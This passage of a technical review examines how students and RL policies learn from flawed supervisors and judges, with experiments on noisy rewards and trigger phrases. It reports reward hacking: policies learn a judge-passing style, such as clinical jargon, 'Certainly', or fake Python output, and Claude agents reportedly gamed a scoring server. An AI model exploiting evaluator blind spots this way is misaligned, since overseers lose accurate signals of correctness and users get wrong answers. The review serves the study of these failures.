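In the most extreme test, each question came with a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict, so the student could match the labels by repeating it. Average recovery dropped from about 20% of the gap to 0.2%, and even with the confidence term it was only about 5%. The test is artificial, but policies in reinforcement learning sometimes have similar information. If a policy can tell from the prompt what kind of judge will score it, it can partly predict the judge's verdict.

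### When a mistake is expensive to copy

Students sometimes correct errors that are entirely systematic. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) labelled film reviews positive if they used "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and left the rest unlabelled. The rule has no randomness, so a positive review that calls the villain horrible and never uses "incredible" is always labelled negative.

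They then trained a simple classifier on the rule's labels, using a pretrained model's representation of each review as input. Among the negative reviews that the rule labelled, the rule was wrong about 11% of the time and the classifier only 4%. Among the positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the classifier 35%. So the classifier corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but none on positive ones, even though the rule and the training were the same for both.

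Their explanation is that a mistake is hard to copy when it has many correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose someone rewrites a mislabelled review so that it means the same thing but uses the other keyword. The rule now labels it correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike has to give both versions the same label, so it can match the wrong label on one only by getting the other wrong. If more neighbours are labelled correctly than incorrectly, the student matches more labels by correcting the mistake.

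The theorem turns this into a bound. Let $a$ be the rule's error rate on one class of reviews, $w$ the share of the rule's labels that the student fails to match, and $u$ the share of reviews where the student labels some paraphrase differently. Then, under conditions on the data, the student's true error is at most

$$w + a\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2a}{1-2a}\,u$$

Here $c$ measures how widely paraphrase connects the correctly labelled reviews to the mislabelled ones. If $c = 0$ and the student treats all paraphrases alike, the bound adds the student's mismatch to the rule's error. Once $c$ exceeds two thirds, the middle term turns negative and the student can make fewer errors than the rule. Lang and colleagues estimated $c$ at 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, which fits the student's results.

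The argument fails if the student can tell the neighbours apart. A student that only counted words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", match the rule perfectly and correct none of its mistakes. In the warfarin case, a judge that passes wrong answers in clinical prose will fail the same answers in plain words. A policy that ignored style would have to treat both versions the same way, but a large language model can easily distinguish them. It can learn that one passes and the other fails without doing worse on other answers.

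### Newer theory and tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the idea of a copyable mistake more exact. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that adjust a linear layer on top of fixed features. In the simplest case, the supervisor's error $e$ splits into a part $e_{\parallel}$ that the student's features can express and a part $e_{\perp}$ that they can't:

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + \|e_{\perp}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\parallel}\|^2$$

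where $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student filters out whatever it can't represent and inherits the rest in full.

A less accurate supervisor can therefore produce a better student. Suppose $A = 1$. One supervisor has an error of 10, but the student's features can express only 1 of it. Another has an error of 4, all of which the features can express. The first supervisor's student has an error of 2. The second's has an error of 5, which is higher than its supervisor's 4.

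Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can generally show which situation applies. Comparing several supervisors reveals where they differ, but not errors they all share. Some correct labels are needed, though possibly not many.

A student can also filter out errors when something keeps it from fitting its labels closely. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analysed regression models with *regularization*, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting fine detail. A suitably regularized student could outperform a supervisor that had learned some noise because it was regularized too little, but a student with the same kind of penalty could never outperform a supervisor that was already regularized enough. In a different, nonlinear model, the student outperformed its supervisor by learning the easy, task-specific part from the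 supervisor and keeping the hard part from its own pretraining.

These accounts suggest that more labels from the same flawed source can eventually hurt, because they let the student imitate the source more exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that large studies of language models have found that the student's advantage collapses as the number of teacher-labelled examples grows, even when the student is far more capable than the teacher. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, in its own framework, that training on biased weak labels doesn't converge to the right answer, and that mixing in a second biased source doesn't generally fix this.

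Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) ran the closest test of a systematic error in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, which studies misleading cues in image collections where a background usually goes with a label. In one, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A supervisor trained on such images partly learns to classify the background. The researchers varied the share of unusual images, such as a waterbird over land, in the supervisor's training set and in the set the supervisor then labelled for the student.

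The students gained most when the share of unusual images in their training data matched the share in the supervisor's. If the supervisor had learned from unbalanced images, giving the student a balanced set made its gains smaller. In the theory, the part of the student's error due to the background is proportional to the squared difference between the two shares, provided the two models represent backgrounds very differently. For example, if 10% of the supervisor's training images were unusual, this part is zero when 10% of the student's are too. When half of the student's are unusual, it is proportional to $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and equals the supervisor's own error due to the background on a balanced test.

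A supervisor's bias does little harm on images like those it learned from, because their background usually gives the right answer. The bias produces wrong labels on unusual images, so a student that sees many of them learns from more wrong labels. Liu and colleagues also found that students gained less when they represented the background much as their supervisors did.

Retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about, with an objective that penalises confident disagreement less, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, which of the supervisor's labels are correct, then trains the student only on the labels predicted to be correct.

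In 2026 Anthropic had its own models search for such methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers, working for seven days with small open models, recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. A group of Claude agents then raised that to 97% in five more days. The result shows that a small student trained only on weak labels can get very close to its best performance on one task, but the agents had access to a server that scored their ideas against trusted answers. Anthropic also says the agents gamed the score in ways it hadn't foreseen. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

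### From labels to rewards

A reward model fitted to human ratings should behave like these students, averaging out the raters' scattered slips and learning any preference they share.

A classifier learns to match the frequencies of its labels, whereas a policy learns to maximise a score, which helps when the judge's errors are random. Suppose a judge passes correct answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. A model that imitated labels with that error rate would give the wrong answer in 20% of samples. A policy that kept increasing its average score would eventually always give the correct answer, though the random errors would slow its learning.

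The same tendency makes a small systematic error worse. Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct plain answers and 95% of wrong clinical ones. A reward model that reproduced these rates would, like the judge, be badly wrong about one kind of answer. But a policy fully optimized against it would give only wrong clinical answers, because they score highest.

A policy's answers also drift away from the ones on which the judge was trained or tested. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a supervisor's bias does the most damage when there is such a mismatch, and *Trust Functions* notes that shifts in the data often amplify the errors in weak labels. Both studies concern fixed datasets, though, so they offer only an analogy.

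Training against an automated judge may also lack some of the protections that the supervised students had. Burns and colleagues' students were trained on a limited number of labels, and many of them did best when training stopped early. An automated judge can keep scoring new answers for as long as the developers pay for it. The policy and its judge may also come from the same family of models and have similar internal features, and the theory predicts that a student inherits the most from its supervisor in that case.

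Pretraining should help a policy as it helped the GPT-4 students, but the 2023 experiments didn't measure what happens to that advantage under sustained pressure to score well. Burns and colleagues trained reward models on weak labels but didn't train a policy against those models, which they left for future work.

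## What do random judge errors do to reinforcement learning?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how much a judge's random errors slow a policy's learning, and when they make the policy worse instead. They analysed Group Relative Policy Optimization with a judge that passes or fails answers. The outcome depends mainly on Youden's index, which W. J. Youden introduced in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests.

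### The gap between good and bad answers

Suppose the policy answers a question badly with probability $p$. With a false positive rate of $\rho^+$ and a false negative rate of $\rho^-$, the judge's Youden's index is

$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+$$

A perfect judge has $J = 1$. If the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, $J = 0$, and if it passes bad answers more often than good ones, $J$ is negative.

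A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, so the average score is

$$q = (1-p)(1-\rho^-) + p\,\rho^+ = (1-\rho^-) - Jp$$

A good answer scores $1-\rho^-$ on average, which is $Jp$ above $q$. A bad answer scores $\rho^+$ on average, which is $J(1-p)$ below it. The algorithm then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the average advantages are

$$\bar A_{\text{good}} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{bad}} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{good}} - \bar A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

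For example, suppose half the policy's answers about drug interactions are bad, and the judge passes 10% of bad answers and fails 15% of good ones. Good answers then score $J = 0.85 - 0.10 = 0.75$ higher than bad ones on average. The average score is 0.475 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so the gap is about 1.50 standard deviations, compared with 2.00 for a perfect judge.

In a group of four good and four bad answers, this judge makes at least one mistake about two times in three, and each mistake pushes the policy the wrong way. Averaged over many groups, though, good answers still earn more reward than bad ones.

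Youden's index can differ a lot from accuracy. On a task where 90% of the policy's answers are bad, a judge that fails every answer is 90% accurate, but its $J$ is 0 and the policy learns nothing from it. A judge that passes every good answer and 60% of the bad ones is only 46% accurate on the same task, but its $J$ is 0.4, so on average it still pushes the policy towards good answers.

### From the gap to the pace of learning

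In the simplest case, with one good answer and one bad one, the probability of the bad answer changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because the algorithm needs both good and bad answers to compare. The other appears because a given adjustment to the model's weights changes a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

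Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether bad answers become rarer or more common. If $J$ is above 0, they become rarer and, with enough training, disappear. If $J$ is 0, the average change is zero and the policy drifts randomly. If $J$ is below 0, bad answers take over.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a judge with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. That holds when half the answers are bad and the judge errs equally in both directions, but the slowdown varies with the task. With the judge in the example, which has $J = 0.75$, training runs at 75% of full speed when half the answers are bad and at about 59% when 90% are bad. On a hard task, a perfect judge passes few answers, so each pass is a strong signal, and a few false positives are enough to weaken it.

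The formula also implies that the policy can't learn an answer it never gives. If $p$ is exactly 1, training changes nothing, however good the judge is. If the policy does give some good answers, whether they become more common depends, in this analysis, on the judge. When the policy has several correct ways to solve a problem, Rad and colleagues show that training concentrates on whichever was most common at the start.

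### Tests on code

To test the formula, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program against a set of tests, then flipped verdicts at random, independently for each program, at rates chosen to give different values of $J$. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 problems they had held back. After 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs, the results were:

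| Youden's index | Bad programs passed | Good programs failed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The policy improved when $J$ was positive, hardly changed when it was 0 and collapsed when it was slightly negative. The collapse was much faster than the formula suggests, since a $J$ of −0.1 should make the policy worse only slowly. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing policy wrote longer programs, which hit the length limit and scored zero whatever their quality. That would have lowered the real $J$ further.

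Training stopped after two passes through the problems, while the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that a noisy judge leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one.

In the two runs with $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The standard deviation of the judge's scores explains at least part of this. At the start, about 87% of the programs were bad. A judge that fails every bad program and 70% of the good ones passes very few, so its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the gap between good and bad programs is about 1.6 standard deviations. A judge that passes every good program and 70% of the bad ones has a standard deviation of about 0.44, which makes the gap about 0.7. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, because the strict judge often passes nothing and the policy then learns nothing from the group.

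By the same formula, false negatives should do more harm once most answers are good. Rad and colleagues derive this for late training. If the judge never fails a good answer, the share of bad answers eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$. If it sometimes fails good answers, the share shrinks only as $1/t$, because the few bad answers no longer stand out among the good ones failed by mistake.

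### Tests on mathematics

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) had already run a larger test in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with an older algorithm, which uses a second network to estimate how well an answer should score instead of comparing answers in a group. They reversed every verdict on randomly chosen questions, so the judge rewarded only wrong answers to those questions. With 40% of questions reversed, $J$ averages $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$.

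The policy still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with no reversed verdicts. Lower reversal rates made little difference. Training failed at a reversal rate of 50%, where $J$ is 0.

These scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the policy learned correctness from a bad judge. Lv and colleagues report a starting accuracy of about 5%, but other researchers measured 41.6% for the untrained model with a different prompt. Much of the rise therefore probably came from the model learning to respond properly to the prompt.

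In another experiment, Lv and colleagues dropped the check on answers and rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "first, I need to". Its accuracy peaked at 70.2%, less than six points below the run with a perfect judge. Accuracy later fell because the model kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of space. They conclude that the model gained most of its ability in pretraining and that reinforcement learning brought it out.

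They also tried open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer. They trained three reward models to accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%, trained a policy against each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the policies' answers to 200 questions. The 85% model's policy won more comparisons than it lost, by 4 percentage points against the 75% model's policy and 25 points against the 65% model's. This setup is closer to ordinary practice, but it isn't a clean test of random error, because a reward model's mistakes probably have patterns. The weaker models' scores also bunched together near the middle, which may have hurt training separately from their accuracy.

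### When slower learning becomes worse learning

Some policies tolerate much less noise. When Lv and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero with 30% of questions reversed. $J$ was 0.4, so the formula predicts only slower learning. Llama had also done much worse than Qwen with no reversals, and Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to its weaker reasoning.

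Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests a possible mechanism. The formula describes the average push, but a real group holds only a few answers, so the policy also moves at random. They compare this to genetic drift, in which a small population can lose a useful gene by chance. If a policy is rarely right, the average push is very weak, so random movement may matter more. Nobody has tested whether this happened to Llama.

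The effect of errors also depends on whether they reverse all the verdicts on a question together or only individual ones. Lv and colleagues reversed them together, reasoning that flipping them one at a time would do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, found that individual flips did more harm. Reversing whole groups at rates up to 15% left the best score within 2 points of a run without added errors, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

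Groups in which every answer is bad may explain this. If the judge reverses all eight verdicts, the scores are still equal and the policy learns nothing. If it reverses only one, that bad answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, as if it were much better than the others. These false advantages cancel out on average, but they add a lot of random movement to the policy.

Developers also stop training at some point, so a delay can become a loss. Many of them add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps training stable but changes where it ends. With the penalty, the reward pushes the policy away from its starting point and the penalty pulls it back. Rad and colleagues show that the two balance at a share of bad answers $p^*$ that satisfies

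$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - \kappa\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^*(1-p^*)$$

where $p_0$ is the share of bad answers at the start, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation at $p^*$, and $\kappa$ measures the strength of the reward's push relative to the penalty. Suppose half the answers are bad at the start and $\kappa$ is 10. With a perfect judge, the policy settles at about 7% bad answers. With the judge from the first example, it settles at about 13%, and further training won't close the difference.

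This may help explain the large losses in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also review. Independent random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model. The experiments fixed the amount of training, used the penalty and removed clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much each update can change the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points, so the unusual set-up probably caused some of the loss.

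### Random rewards that improved one family of models

A judge that passes or fails answers by tossing a coin has a $J$ of 0, so the policy should only drift. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against such a judge, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Training on correct rewards added 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer added 24.1. Gains were also large when the coin's pass rate was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, but a rate of zero produced none, as expected. The same training did little for Llama and for OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse.

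Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues found one candidate, writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. It was right in 61% of the answers with code and 28% of those without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to almost 96%.

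They then changed the prompt to make the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", without any further training, and its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening cut the accuracy of an instruction-trained Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code therefore seems to explain much of the gain, but not all of it, because rewarding known wrong answers worked about as well on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld reward from any answer that contained code.

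Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards encourage the habit because of clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can rise in each round. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 60% can rise to 72%, but one with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%, so the limit favours what the model already tends to do. In their experiments, runs without clipping did not reliably reproduce the gain, and some got better or worse by chance. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* keeps this explanation.

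Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated an upper bound on the effect of clipping under random rewards and concluded that clipping gives the policy no useful signal. Clipping made the policy's answers more predictable, but that alone did not make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen.

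Others think the model had memorized the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems newer than either model, Qwen didn't reproduce the missing text of any problem.

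Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic problems to ensure it had not seen them before. Only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. These results match the formula's predictions for $J$ = 1, 0 and −1, respectively.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of the model's internal activity, supports the memory explanation. It traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it tests questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which the researchers assume had leaked into the model's pretraining data. Part of the conclusion therefore comes from the choice of questions.

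Memorized answers can't be the full explanation either. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. But it stopped writing code when they rewrote the same problem as a different story, which suggests that it had learned a method for problems worded in a certain way.

Some of the gain may also come from how researchers measured the starting point. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen models without chat training did much worse when the prompt used a chat format, and much of the improvement during training only restored the accuracy they already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

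Researchers still disagree about the cause, partly because their studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. They agree more about what the gains mean. Shao and colleagues say in their revised summary that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in capability. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

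An accuracy gain under a noisy judge is therefore weak evidence that the judge taught the policy anything, unless the researchers also report the gain from a coin-toss reward. Rad and colleagues did, and on their code problems the coin toss added only 0.6 points. Lv and colleagues ran a similar control, with the reward reversed on half the questions, and the policy failed to learn. Both results support the claim that policies can learn from a noisy signal, although Lv and colleagues' phrase experiment suggests that the policy mostly learned to use skills it already had. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

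### The assumption behind the result

The derivation assumes that the judge's errors are random, so the policy can't change $\rho^+$ or $\rho^-$ by choosing one kind of answer over another. These rates may still change over time for other reasons, in which case the sign of $J$ at each moment determines the direction of learning.

In the made-up medical example, Judge B flips one verdict in ten at random, so its $J$ is 0.8. Judge A errs only by passing wrong answers written in heavy clinical vocabulary. It passes 2 of the 50 wrong answers in every hundred, so its $J$ is 0.96. By the formula, Judge A would therefore be the better teacher. But its $J$ falls to 0 if the policy learns to write every answer in heavy clinical vocabulary.

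In both the code and the mathematics experiments, the researchers chose at random which verdicts to flip, so the added errors met the assumption by design. A real judge's errors may or may not meet it.

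## What changes when the judge's errors depend on the answer?

The analysis of random errors treats all bad answers alike. If a judge passes some kinds of bad answer more often than others, training changes the mix of bad answers, which changes the judge's error rates.

### A worked example

Suppose half of a policy's answers about drug interactions are correct, and the judge passes 85% of them. Another 48% are wrong and written in plain language, and the judge fails them all. The last 2% are wrong but use heavy clinical vocabulary, the trigger that makes the judge pass every one.

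This judge passes 2 of every 50 wrong answers, or 4%, so its Youden's index is $J = 0.85 - 0.04 = 0.81$. The judge with random errors in the last section's example had a $J$ of 0.75, so the new judge is better by this measure.

Rad and colleagues model competition between types of answer with an equation that biologists use for natural selection. In its simplest form,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

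where $x_i$ is the share of answers of type $i$, $r_i$ is that type's average score and $\bar r$ is the average over all answers. Types that score above average spread, and the others shrink. Wrong clinical answers score 1 and correct answers score 0.85, so the ratio between them grows at a rate of 0.15:

$$\frac{x_{\text{wrong, clinical}}}{x_{\text{correct}}} = \frac{0.02}{0.50}\,e^{0.15t}$$

The ratio starts at 1/25 and reaches 1 when $t = \ln 25 / 0.15 \approx 21$. The time units are arbitrary.

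| Time | Correct | Wrong, plain | Wrong, clinical | Average score | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 81% | 14% | 4% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 91% | 1% | 8% | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 85% | 0% | 15% | 0.87 | −0.15 |
| 21 | 52% | 0% | 48% | 0.92 | −0.15 |
| 40 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.99 | −0.15 |

Training works well at first because most wrong answers score nothing. As those disappear, the judge passes a growing share of the wrong answers that remain, so $J$ falls. Accuracy peaks when $J$ reaches zero, just before time 5. A $J$ measured before training therefore gives little information about its sign later.

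The judge's average score rises throughout, so it gives no sign that accuracy has started to fall. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved a general version of this point in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose the same judge passes only correct answers in one world but passes some wrong answers in another. Training produces the same record of questions, answers and verdicts in both worlds, so telling them apart requires information from outside that record about which answers are correct.

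The example omits a factor in the last section's learning formula that slows the growth of rare answers. With that factor, the clinical answers would at first become rarer relative to the correct ones and take far longer to overtake them, and a real run might end before they did.

### When correct answers can carry the trigger

The wrong clinical answers outscore the correct ones only because the judge fails 15% of the correct ones. If it passed every correct answer, both types would score 1 and their ratio would stay the same. The plain wrong answers would disappear, leaving 50 correct answers for every 2 wrong ones, or 96% accuracy. Without the trigger, random false negatives would only slow learning.

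When the judge fails some correct plain answers, training also favors using the trigger in correct answers. Suppose the policy starts with 48% correct plain answers, 2% correct clinical ones, 48% wrong plain ones and 2% wrong clinical ones. The judge still fails 15% of the correct plain answers and passes everything in clinical vocabulary. Clinical answers eventually replace the plain ones, but right and wrong clinical answers earn the same score, so they stay equally common. Accuracy rises above 90% and then falls back to its starting value of 50%, while $J$ falls to 0. Accuracy would have ended at 75% if three quarters of the clinical answers had been correct at the start, and at 10% if only a tenth had been.

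*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) gives the general result that any two answers to a question that earn the same reward keep their starting odds relative to each other under this kind of update. The same holds for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting model. On this account, training removes the answers the judge rejects and leaves the mixture of right and wrong among the rest unchanged.

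Real networks depart from this account, because the same weights produce every answer. How far they depart is a question for experiments.

### Triggers planted in an arithmetic judge

Egashira and colleagues tested this most directly. They had models solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and added known errors to the checker. They trained two models that had not been through chat training, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization. Each run lasted 500 steps, and at each step the model answered 64 new questions four times each.

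Some of the added errors were random, and others depended on the answer. One judge failed correct answers that used a common marker for setting equations on their own line, and another failed correct answers that didn't use it. Two judges passed wrong answers near the true value, one within 10% and the other within 100%. The last two passed any answer that contained a particular word, "Certainly" for one and "python" for the other. After training, the researchers tested each model on 500 new questions, with 16 attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that were correct.

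| Error in the judge | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers with the equation marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Fails correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
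| Passes answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the runs into three outcomes. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused a *delay*, in which the policy learned more slowly but ended near the accuracy it reached with a perfect judge. The near-miss judges and the "Certainly" judge caused a *plateau*, in which accuracy rose but stalled well below that level. The "python" judge caused a *collapse*, leaving the policy far worse than before training.

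"Delay" may understate the harm in some of the runs. When the judge randomly marked half of OLMo's correct answers wrong, OLMo finished 13.5 points behind, and nobody trained it longer to see whether it would catch up.

The two words led to different results because the policies learned a way of writing along with each word. Under the "Certainly" judge, they opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum as usual. Under the "python" judge, they wrote something that looked like Python code, made up its output and gave that as the answer. For the sum above, which comes to 79.637, one policy reported −33.054. The untrained Qwen model solved 86.2% of the questions at least once in 16 tries, but only 4.0% after training with the "python" judge. With the "Certainly" judge it solved 90.0%, nearly the 91.0% it solved with a perfect judge, so it could still do the sums but did them less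 reliably.

These patterns held across three repeated runs, two other training algorithms and a larger OLMo model with 32 billion parameters. They didn't all hold for a Qwen model that was already instruction-tuned. That model never wrote "python" during training, so the error had no effect on it.

### Which triggers do damage

To predict the outcome from the trigger, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

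$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that answer $y_i$ would have received from a perfect judge. In a group of two correct and two wrong answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If all groups were like this, the conditional advantage would be +1 for a phrase that appeared only in correct answers, −1 for one that appeared only in wrong answers, and 0 for one unrelated to correctness.

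The researchers collected 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model and listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 policies, each against a judge that passed any answer containing one of the phrases. Four of the phrases show the range of results:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
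|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To answer correctly without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in normal working |

Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse when they were common, but rare ones mostly faded and did no harm. Phrases with a positive advantage led to a plateau whether common or rare, because they spread along with correct working until the judge passed nearly everything.

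The results make sense if training is a race between correct arithmetic and the trigger. These judges passed every correct answer, so the trigger earned no more reward than being right. But only about one answer in six was correct at the start, so a phrase that already appeared in 13% of answers, most of them wrong, was almost as common a source of reward as correct arithmetic. Once a policy had learned to repeat the prompt in every answer, all its answers passed, and it had no incentive to go back to arithmetic. A phrase found in 6% of answers probably spread too slowly to reach that point.

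This evidence is suggestive but imprecise, because each phrase had only a single, shorter run on one model. Even the rare phrases appeared in one answer in twenty, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a trigger that appears once in ten thousand answers.

The natural-selection equation implies that a trigger can beat correct answers in the long run only if the judge passes it more often. When Egashira and colleagues made the judge pass answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse, recovered after about 100 steps and finished somewhat below normal. At 50%, the policies ignored the trigger and learned almost normally.

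Some triggers are hard to produce. When the judge passed wrong answers whose length fell within a set range, the policies mostly failed to hit the range, and the error only delayed learning. The main exception was a range around 300 tokens, about the length answers reached under a perfect judge. The policies hit that range often enough that learning plateaued.

### Near misses

Policies trained against judges that accepted near misses stalled without using any special wording. Within about 50 steps, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Each group of four answers then had equal scores, so there was no advantage to learn from. The policies kept doing rough arithmetic because the judges rewarded it.

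Accepting wrong answers just above or just below the true value, but not both, did more harm than accepting them on both sides, as described in the first section. The harm was greatest for OLMo.

The same error can also affect policies differently. The instruction-trained Qwen model collapsed under every near-miss judge the researchers tried until they cut the tolerance to 0.01% of the true value. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce near misses, so rewarding them taught it nothing useful.

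### When the judge fails good answers

Systematic false negatives did much less damage to accuracy. In the most extreme test, the judge failed every answer in English, so a policy could earn reward only by answering correctly in another language. At first, the judge failed almost every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but after a longer delay than with the other false negatives.

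A policy can avoid whatever makes the judge reject correct answers, and the judge then scores its answers correctly. But training pushes the policy towards whatever makes the judge accept wrong answers.

But accuracy understates what the policies learned from the judge's mistake. A model that answers English questions in Chinese has learned the error thoroughly, and the arithmetic test doesn't measure this, even though a correct warning wouldn't help the warfarin patient if it were in a language they couldn't read.

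A policy also can't avoid some false negatives. If a judge fails every answer to questions about children's doses, for example, the policy learns nothing about how to answer them.

False negatives and false positives can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the "Certainly" trigger, giving the rule priority. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly", and was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, although neither error alone had caused that.

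### Adding a perfect judge now and then

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty judge with a perfect one on some of the training steps. For the errors that caused plateaus, a perfect judge on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the "python" error, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required a perfect judge on every second step.

In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty judge then passed every answer, so its steps had no effect, and the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect judge. It became good at arithmetic, which is better than a plateau, but still using the trigger would matter if it were something worse than "Certainly".

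### Errors tied to particular questions

A judge can also make the same mistake every time without creating a trick the policy can use on other questions. Suppose an answer key wrongly lists ibuprofen as safe with warfarin. The judge will pass that answer whenever the question comes up, but repeating its wording won't earn a pass on other questions.

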